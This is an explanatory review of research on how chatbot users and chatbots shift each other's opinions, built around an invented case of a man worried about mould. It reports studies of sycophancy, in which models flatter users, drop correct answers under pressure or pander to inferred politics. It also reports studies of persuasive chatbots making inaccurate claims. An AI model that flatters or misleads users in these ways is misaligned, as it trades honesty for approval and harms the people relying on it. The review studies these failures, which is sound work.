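# How users and chatbots change each other's beliefs over repeated conversations

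## What can change when a person and a chatbot keep talking

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers a person's messages using a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue the text it receives. People ask chatbots for facts and advice, argue with them about politics and tell them about their lives, and many return to the same one day after day. Over time, the replies can change what the person thinks, and what the person writes can change the replies. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion active users by early November 2026, up from one billion two months before, according to remarks by OpenAI's Adam Fry reported in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). That is the company's own count, and it includes everyone who uses the product, whatever they use it for.

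In an invented case, a man finds black mould behind his wardrobe, remembers he has been tired for weeks, and asks a chatbot whether the mould is making him ill. The chatbot replies that mould can irritate the airways but seldom makes a healthy adult seriously ill, and that tiredness has many other causes. Two days later he comes back with a forum post and a complaint that his doctor never listens. This time the chatbot calls his suspicion understandable and lists symptoms that other people attribute to mould. The following week, the chatbot asks in its first reply how he has slept since he moved the bed. By then he has stopped mentioning other causes and is looking at flats across town.

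Following such a case requires numbers, even rough ones. The question "How dangerous is this mould to him?" can be answered on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 10 (grave danger). On the first day he would have answered 8, and a reader of the chatbot's reply might place it at 6. Each number is a stance, which is the position that a person reports on a question or that a chatbot's text expresses. The gap is the distance between the two stances, here 2 points. When the gap shrinks, the stances have converged, whichever side moved.

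### What it means for a chatbot to have a stance

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured the stances of both people and a chatbot. They assigned each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants read a fixed statement against their own view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to start on the opposite side. Participants rated their agreement and, separately, their confidence before and afterwards. To measure the model's closing stance, the researchers gave it the transcript and asked for a rating, a confidence score and a written argument. Human readers and a second model then checked which side a sample of the arguments took. These measurements describe the text the model produced, not what, if anything, it believes.

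The man's belief about the mould outlasts the conversation. It affects where he sleeps and what he reads, and it would take some effort to talk him out of it. The chatbot's stance is less stable. If he asked his original question in a new conversation, on an account without memory, the answer would probably be near 6 again. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models shifted their answers when researchers rephrased the question, larger models less than smaller ones. In 15-turn conversations, *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) records nearly two changes of stance per conversation for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the steadiest of the three models tested.

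People also guard some beliefs more closely than others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looks for the same tendency in models. It treats any output that presents a proposition as true as an endorsement, which again leaves inner belief aside. The researchers pressed sixteen models on five plain facts without offering any evidence against them. Some models that at first corrected the user came to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, after the researchers argued that the user and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the newer models held out longer. Because the researchers were searching for arguments that work, their results show that models can give up such facts under pressure, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

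Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot ever believes anything. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) sets out the sceptical argument that a system without beliefs or intentions cannot assert anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that carrying information, such as the name of the French capital, is not enough for belief. Lederman and Mahowald describe the rival view, interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

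One can test this, at least in part. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. One field was medical, with cases about whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Depending on the question, the model had to give a probability, make a decision or bet at stated odds. If the model acts on something like a belief, one hidden number per case should predict its answers to all 16 questions. For the most capable models, it largely did. The predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

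No user argued with the models in these tests, so they show only that a model's answers are consistent with one another at one moment. The answers could still change under pressure a few turns later. Smolin and Wilder also found that the hidden number changes while a model reasons, which is a reason to attribute the belief, if there is one, to the single conversation rather than to the model in general. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by argument, proposing that one may usefully treat the character that persists through a conversation as having beliefs. The dispute changes little for the man with the mould, because the text he reads states a position either way.

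### How a chatbot adapts to people

A chatbot adapts to a user most quickly through the text of their conversation. Whenever the user sends a message, the software passes the model everything the two have written so far, called the context, and the model computes its next reply from that. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change. So the adaptation can show in the next reply, but it applies only to this user and ends with the conversation unless the chatbot has some form of memory.

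Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call the process in-context updating and point out that it is mostly useful. If the man mentions that he has asthma, the answer should change. To see how much depends on the user in particular, they took multiple-choice questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer, varying the source of the sentence. The models followed the sentence when it came from the user, more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work, and less often when it came from an unnamed third party. Telling the models that only an independent grader, and never the user, would see the answer made little difference. On factual questions, then, a chatbot can drift towards a user's view without anything that resembles a wish to please, because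 the user's claim is part of the text it works from. The experiment cannot show whether the same is true of sympathy and moral support, which have no answer key.

Stored memory extends this over weeks and months. Between sessions, the software writes notes about the user and adds them to the context of the next conversation. In the invented case, a note such as "worried about mould illness, distrusts his doctor" would already be there before the man typed anything. Memory is one form of personalization, which means tailoring replies to what a system knows about an individual. A questionnaire or a settings page can also supply that information. All of these concern one user at a time.

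The evidence that memory increases agreement is fairly direct. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on the same 200 queries with and without the user's stored memories. Unwarranted agreement was substantially lower in every model without the memories, though about 30 per cent of replies without them still failed the test. That figure may be too high, because the model that graded the replies could see the memories in both conditions and may have marked a reply down for matching a belief that the chatbot had never read. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory also changed the tone of replies, which contained more affirmations and more deference whoever the user was.

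The person also remembers earlier conversations, so their attitudes can change even if the chatbot keeps no memory of them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a running summary of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a survey, and the third group's kept nothing. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed over the week mainly through repeated exposure and less through personalization. These are attitudes to the chatbot rather than opinions about the world, and five days is a short period.

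Training on human ratings takes weeks or months to reach users, but it then affects everyone who uses that version of the chatbot, including people who never rated a reply. Before releasing each version, a company collects judgements about which of several replies people prefer, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score well. Shapira and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm them, and that the models trained to predict those ratings also give such replies higher scores. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users soon reported that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions, and the company began to withdraw it within days.

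These routes work together. Training affects how readily a model's answers shift towards the text it is given, while the conversation and the stored notes determine what that text includes about a particular user.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the evidence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term in AI research to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra about systems that do whatever makes their overseers happy in the short term. Researchers have since measured it in ways that hardly overlap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, approval of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem.

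Not every movement towards the user is sycophancy, either. If the chatbot goes from 6 to 8 because the man reports asthma and a poor result on a lung test, the change is warranted. If it does so because he writes that he just knows, the change is sycophantic, even if the mould later turns out to be dangerous. Shapira and colleagues judge updates by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves right.

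### Four ways a conversation can end

With the man starting at 8 and the chatbot at 6, there are four outcomes worth naming.

| Outcome | User | Chatbot | Gap | Who ends farther from the midpoint, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring: the chatbot moves to the user | 8 → 8 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 0 | chatbot |
| Persuasion: the user moves to the chatbot | 8 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 2 → 0 | neither |
| Meeting in between: both move | 8 → 7 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 0 | chatbot |
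| Mutual reinforcement: both pass their starting points | 8 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 2 | both |

Mirroring, persuasion and meeting in between all close the gap, and only mutual reinforcement leaves both sides more extreme. Extremity is the distance of a stance from the midpoint of the scale, so the man starts with an extremity of 3 and the chatbot with 1. For any starting positions, if both sides finish between them, the side that started farther from the midpoint cannot become more extreme. Both can therefore become more extreme only if at least one moves outside that range.

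The size of the gap between the two estimates is a poor guide to how they have changed. In the table, mutual reinforcement leaves the gap at 2. Had the chatbot gone to 9, the gap would have shrunk to 1, and the pair would have counted as converging even though both were moving toward the end of the scale. The gap can also grow if two parties who start on opposite sides drive each other further apart, as people do in a quarrel. Even when the gap closes without such escalation, whether that is an improvement depends on which estimate was better to begin with. If the evidence supports 6, persuasion corrects the man, while mirroring replaces the chatbot's sound answer with a worse one. But if the man knows something about his lungs that makes 8 the better estimate, persuasion misleads him and mirroring corrects the chatbot.

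Jiang and colleagues sorted 166 conversations by how the gap between the user's and the chatbot's positions changed. In 89 of them, the gap closed mainly because the chatbot moved. They had no separate category for conversations in which the two reinforced each other's views, and their design made it unlikely that both would move in the same direction, since the chatbot always started on the opposite side. News reports of users who became deluded describe something closer to a user bringing a hunch to a chatbot that already half agrees.

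### Extremity, confidence and variety

The extremity of a stance and a person's confidence in it are separate quantities. On the first day, the man rates the danger at 8 and gives that estimate a 60 per cent chance of being about right. A month later he still rates it at 8, but he is now 95 per cent sure. Someone else might be just as sure of a moderate rating of 5. A study that records only ratings will miss the man's rise in confidence. A person and a chatbot can also reinforce each other in this way, with each one's statements making the other's more confident while both ratings stay the same.

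Sokol and colleagues distinguish a belief's certainty from its centrality, which is how much else a person would have to revise if the belief turned out to be false. Once the man has moved house over the mould and fallen out with his doctor, he would have to revise far more to give up the idea than he would have on the first day, however certain he says he is.

Change in one person's views also differs from change in the variety of views across a population. If three users at 4, 5 and 6 all talk to a chatbot that stays at 8, and all end up agreeing with it, each becomes more extreme and their views become identical. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. If the chatbot had mirrored each user instead, they would have kept their positions and their differences. Users at 2 and 8 who each move one point towards a chatbot at 5 become both more moderate and more alike. A single transcript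 can't show whether variety has changed, because a user's move from 5 to 8 looks the same whether a million others are also moving to 8 or are moving in different directions.

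## How chatbots move towards the user's opinion

In the invented case, the chatbot came to agree with the man's suspicion about the mould within two days, although he gave it no new evidence about his health. The company's training methods, the text of the conversation and the chatbot's own earlier replies can all contribute to this kind of shift.

### Why a model drifts

Chatbots become inclined to agree with users because training rewards the replies that raters prefer. Even raters who don't enjoy flattery will mark down a reply that corrects a false claim they believe, because they sincerely think the correction is wrong. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a test for sycophancy in longer conversations, reports that Perez and colleagues showed that models adopt opinions the user has stated, and that Wei and colleagues reduced this tendency with a small amount of extra training.

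The user's messages then give the model something to agree with. As a conversation grows, more of the context consists of the user's claims, in the user's words. The man writes about damp, headaches and a doctor who doesn't listen, but not about his late nights, so a chatbot that answers only what he asks can give him a one-sided picture without saying anything false. His phrasing matters as well. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests in which models agreed more often when the user expressed a belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

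The chatbot's own replies also become part of the context. Once it has called the man's suspicion understandable, its next reply will usually be consistent with that, because the program is built to continue text. In theory, one concession therefore makes another more likely, but direct evidence for this is scarce. Jain and colleagues describe one indirect sign from a benchmark called SycEval, in which models sided with the user more often when the user's opinion came in the opening question than when the user objected after the model had answered. Perhaps models tend to stick to an answer they have already given, in which case they would also tend to stick to a concession. But an opinion in the opening question may instead shape the answer before the model has worked anything out. A cleaner test would delete the concessions from a transcript, leave the user's messages unchanged, and check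 whether the next reply returned to the original position. The result would matter most for very long exchanges, including those in which users became deluded.

### A chatbot instructed to disagree

Jiang and colleagues had people debate GPT-4o, and the debates show how far a chatbot moves towards the user's opinion. A control group of 89 people read a statement instead of debating and could also search the web. Another 88 people debated a standard chatbot, which had no information about them. The remaining 89 debated a personalized chatbot, whose instructions contained their age, education and occupation, a one-sentence self-description, their answers to some general survey questions, and the opinion and argument they had just written on the topic. The researchers converted the agreement ratings from a nine-point scale to a five-point one.

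| Group | Average change, users | Average change, chatbot | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | 0 | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

After adjusting for topic and comparing with the control group, the researchers estimated that the standard chatbot moved 1.20 points and users moved 0.12 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between chatbot and user fell by half, from 3.46 points to 1.71. A move of 1.20 points typically brought the chatbot closer to neutral but not over to the user's side.

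Set next to each other, 1.20 and 0.12 make people look more stubborn than they were. People in the control group also changed their ratings, by 0.75 points on average, and the 0.12 is only what a conversation added to that. The chatbot's figure had nothing to subtract, because the control group's model took part in no conversation and counted as unmoved. Before any subtraction, users changed by 0.87 points and the standard chatbot by 1.19. These averages also ignore direction, so a participant who hardened against the chatbot counts as having moved. In 22 of the 84 standard conversations, the gap closed mainly because the user gave ground, against 44 in which the chatbot did. (The paper says that it analysed 259 people, but its group sizes of 83, 84 and 82 add up to 249. The difference is too small to overturn the main result.)

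A more serious reason for doubt is that GPT-4o argued its side only because an instruction told it to. The researchers took its starting position from that instruction and asked it for a rating only after the debate. If GPT-4o would by default have given a balanced answer about, say, compulsory community service, some of its movement to the middle may have been a return to that default, whatever the user said. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which chatbots drifted away from their instructed personas when users pressed them. A stance that comes from training may be harder to change. Researchers could test this by not telling the model which side to argue and recruiting people who already disagree with it.

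Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization made both the chatbot and its users move more, though I would be cautious about that conclusion. After adjustment, the personalized chatbot moved 1.46 points, compared with 1.20 for the standard one. Users of the personalized chatbot moved 0.18 points, compared with 0.12 for users of the standard one.

The raw difference between the two chatbots is 0.29 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, based on a simple calculation from the published averages and spreads. The personalized chatbot also started with the participant's written argument, so it had more of their reasoning to respond to as well as more facts about them. Six people in the personalized group moved so far that they and the chatbot swapped sides. The paper's text reports no such case in the standard group, but its table counts one. Six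 people are too few to support a claim about how personalization affects users.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the persuasion strategies in each participant's messages and any change of stance in the chatbot's replies. Participants most often appealed to emotion, and 40 per cent of those appeals preceded a change by the chatbot. Personal stories were rarer but also among the most effective. In a debate on whether high schools should require community service, one participant described logging the most service hours in the class while playing two sports and taking college courses. GPT-4o praised the story and moved towards the participant's view. Such a story is hard to dispute and invites praise, even though one student's experience is weak evidence for what a school should require of everyone.

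Some of these labels are questionable. When a participant called the sale of location data dystopian, the chatbot replied that it understood the concern and that such collection can feel intrusive. GPT-4.1 labelled this reply a change of stance, but *FIGS* distinguishes acknowledging a concern from endorsing a claim, and the reply might only be a polite acknowledgment. This doubt affects the turn-by-turn results more than the closing ratings. The turn-by-turn results also show both sides changing less often as the debates went on. This could be because the chatbot increasingly stuck to what it had already written, or because both sides had run out of new things to say.

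Participants noticed part of the movement. Judging by their ratings, people in the standard group thought the gap between their opinions and the chatbot's had closed by about 2.3 points on a nine-point scale. The measured change, converted to the same scale, was about 3.5 points. At least half of the people in each chatbot group rated the chatbot's sycophancy at the midpoint or higher, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the standard and personalized chatbots.

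### Chatbots and political personas

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a model in place of the human user. In January and February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 played 15 characters, combining five political identities, from far left to far right, with a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. Each character argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in 100 runs, without naming its ideology. The main chatbot tested was ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated the exercise with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations.

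The character was instructed to persuade the chatbot and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. It ended the chat with one codeword if it had and another if success looked impossible. Some of its assigned opinions were ones that almost anybody would accept, such as that elections should be secure and transparent, so a chatbot that agreed from the beginning could count as persuaded. The effect of tone is also unclear. Bisbee and colleagues write that the confrontational characters drew the strongest pandering, but judging by the codewords, those characters usually won the least agreement. Their rates ranged from 50 to 89 per cent, depending on their politics, compared with 68 to 98 per cent for the sympathetic characters.

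It seems clear that the chatbots moved rather than the characters. In most conditions, GPT-4o classified the characters as holding their positions in more than 85 per cent of conversations. The characters almost never gave up their positions entirely.

The questions asked after each conversation provide better evidence because their wording was the same for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to far-right characters about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and to centrists and liberals over 85 per cent of the time. The remaining answers tended to mention concerns or allegations before saying that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT told almost every character that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and its account of the main cause of global warming didn't vary with the character's politics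 either. How much the answers shifted towards the character's views therefore depended on the subject. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the vaccine question left less room for hedging, and that the companies have strong reasons to avoid medical misinformation.

Scripted characters express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit. They also analyzed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored both sides' wording from −1 to +1 using 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. Among conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42, so the pattern is not merely due to different kinds of people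 asking about different things. A chatbot can repeat a user's term without sharing the user's opinion, but its answer can still adopt the user's framing.

### Memory, profiles and long conversations

Jain and colleagues tested how a user's past chats affect a model's answers. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels, adapted from posts on an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Using a method from Cheng and colleagues, they counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered separately with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

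| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a profile of a few paragraphs had a much larger effect than the complete history. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the history did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. *PersistBench* found less unwarranted agreement when models could not see stored memories, which supports the broader point that memory matters. Neither study could measure how much of the effect would appear in a commercial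 product, because companies do not let outside researchers reach their memory features through the interface that such experiments use.

Text unrelated to the user also raised agreement in some models. When the researchers replaced the students' histories with unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because many of the long contexts made it produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard them. In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the unrelated text raised agreement about as much as the students' own conversations did. Length alone may make these models more likely to agree.

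Unlike flattery, mirroring a user's political views required the model to have some idea of what they were. Two of the models wrote short explanations of policy with and without the chat history, and the students rated how closely each version reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference, but it did when the model could guess the student's politics. Explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the student scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than those from a model with no picture at all.

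Memory software supplies such clues in three steps. It extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the ones that look relevant to a later question, and formats them for the model. Any of these steps can introduce errors. In the mould case, the extraction step might shorten "wonders whether the mould is making him ill" to "has mould illness", and a week later the chatbot would repeat his own guess to him as fact. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and concluded that such systems may increase sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) examines how the model handles a note it has been given. Depending on the case, the model should use the note, limit its influence, update it or ignore it.

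Long contexts can also change a model's opinions and behaviour when no user is present. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. The models then debated another model for up to ten rounds and answered again. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 per cent. When the opponent used a specific persuasion technique, such as supplying relevant facts, GPT-5 changed as many as 72.7 per cent. Stated opinions changed early, while changes in behaviour, measured by which software tools the models chose for a task, continued to grow as the conversation lengthened.

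Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent, generally in the direction of the text. Because the opposing views came from another model or a book, these experiments measure how easily context changes a model's stance, but they cannot show whether models move more readily towards the opinion of the person they are talking to.

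### Good arguments or accommodation

A chatbot should change its answer when a user makes a good argument. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been too easily persuaded by strong opinions, rather than flattering people. To separate persuasion from accommodation, a researcher has to vary the user's opinion while keeping the arguments the same. For example, the man with the mould and his sister, who thinks he is exaggerating, could each paste the same forum post into a new conversation. If the post persuades the chatbot, both should get roughly the same estimate of the danger, whereas a chatbot that follows the user's opinion will raise its estimate for him and lower it for her.

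Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how models' answers changed when users said who they were but made no arguments. They put 500 divisive questions from American opinion surveys to six models. When users didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. It rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and stayed about the same when the user claimed to be an academic researcher.

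The user offered no arguments, so arguments cannot explain those shifts. However, the models might have taken the introduction, which began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request to answer in that role. A follow-up test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Before answering, the models had to name the option the user wanted to hear. They named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time with no introduction and 19 per cent of the time with the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that such reports may not describe the computation that produces an answer, but the reports do show that a single sentence changed what the models treated as the expected reply.

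Some of the earlier results are consistent with this. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, several models became more agreeable even though the student's chat history contained no argument about the quarrel in question. Bisbee and colleagues asked their chatbots for restaurant and book recommendations. ChatGPT gave 39 per cent of its health-food suggestions to the far-left characters and 66 per cent of its George Orwell recommendations to the far-right ones. An even split among the five identities would have given each 20 per cent. The chatbot was plainly using a guess about the user's politics where politics had no bearing, although a restaurant recommendation is not an opinion.

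Questions with known answers allow a different check. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly without pressure. The researchers then push back while the model's reasoning and answer are still in view. Because the first answer was right, switching to another cannot be an improvement. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* also checks whether accuracy falls when models give way, to tell harmful sycophancy from benign updating. A model that never changed its answer would pass such tests, but it would also reject valid corrections. SycoBench-600, a set of test questions that *FIGS* describes, therefore reports how selectively models accept corrections as well as how often they give in. These methods are hard to apply to questions without a known answer,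 such as whether community service should be compulsory.

Geng and colleagues tried to remove the arguments from the texts their models had read by masking up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. This did not consistently reduce the shift in the models' opinions. With Grok 4 and conservative texts, the rate of change was 90 per cent both before and after masking 200 sentences. This suggests that a text's general slant can shift a model's opinions even without its specific arguments. But the researchers selected sentences by similarity of topic, so they may have left in arguments that never mention the subject of the survey question.

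Chatbots therefore sometimes move towards a user's opinion even when the user gives no argument for it, and the shift can be large. It is unknown how much of the 1.20-point shift in Jiang and colleagues' debates happened this way, because participants gave their opinions and reasons together. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by giving a chatbot the same messages under two user profiles, one for the motion and one against.

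### Whether newer models mirror less

The evidence does not show that newer models are steadily becoming less sycophantic. GPT 5.1, released in November 2025, was the only model that did not become significantly more agreeable when given the students' histories or their profiles, but its baseline rate of sycophantic replies was higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5, released a few months earlier, did worse than the older GPT-4o in the study by Törnberg and Schimmel. GPT-5 was one of the two models that moved furthest after the conservative introduction, while GPT-4o was the only one of the six that stayed left of centre on a separate political questionnaire. GPT-5 also changed its answers more often than the three other models that Geng and colleagues tested in debates. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than its predecessor on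 sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, but this is the company's measurement of its own model.

These tests differ so much that a model can do well on one and badly on another. One measures whether a model's judgement of a quarrel changes when a profile mentions the user's hobbies, while another measures whether its answers change when users say which political party they support. The comparisons also only cover models up to 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

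Most tests of this shift also involve short exchanges. *SPINE* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks used brief or scripted sequences of objections, five turns in one case. Its own conversations run for up to 25 turns, and each new challenge is generated from the model's last reply. This is closer to what a determined user does, because someone who wins a small concession one day can quote it back to the chatbot the next.

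## How users move towards the chatbot's opinion

The debates run by Jiang and colleagues moved users' opinions hardly any closer to the chatbot's than reading did, but other experiments have found that a chatbot can shift political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups, because most persuasion studies compare the chatbot's users with people who saw no argument.

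How far users move also depends on what the chatbot is doing. A company or campaign can instruct it to persuade users. It can have a slant that users don't notice and its developers may not have intended. Or it can argue against a false belief, which most people would call help rather than influence.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. People could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation,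 a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

Some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. That is about 0.12 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale that Jiang and colleagues used, close to the 0.12 they found. The match is partly luck, since their averages ignore the direction of each change, but it suggests that the two results are consistent. Much of a chatbot's effect comes from the argument itself, and the conversation adds to it.

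The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging, was less effective than either. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points on average. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

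Training a chatbot to persuade need not be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would move the user most, and the chatbot sent that one. This method helped a small model that anybody can download move users' opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable claims, and to make those claims less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods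 would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A model that has to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

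Later experiments suggest that the amount chatbots write also helps them persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. The chatbots shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the chatbots to human speed and length, they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received further coaching. People could hardly tell when they were being given false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

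Opinions about candidates move less than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the shift at about 2 to 3 points out of 100 in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. That is small compared with the policy results but large for an election campaign, because they estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

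The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate than if it had supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
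| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, in many cases, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by 10 points or more. A similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, also produced double-digit shifts. Shifts may have been smaller in the US presidential race because most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump by late 2024, whereas few people have a settled view on psychedelics. The researchers did not test this explanation.

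In Canada, when Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the chatbot's effect on support for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. But the restriction made no significant difference to support for Carney, or to vote choices in Poland, so facts may matter less for candidates than for policies. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the truth.

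### Slants that users don't notice

When people ask a chatbot about history or politics, it usually hasn't been instructed to persuade them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary factual summaries can still shift opinions. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was given no political instruction or was told to take a liberal or conservative view. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

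| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

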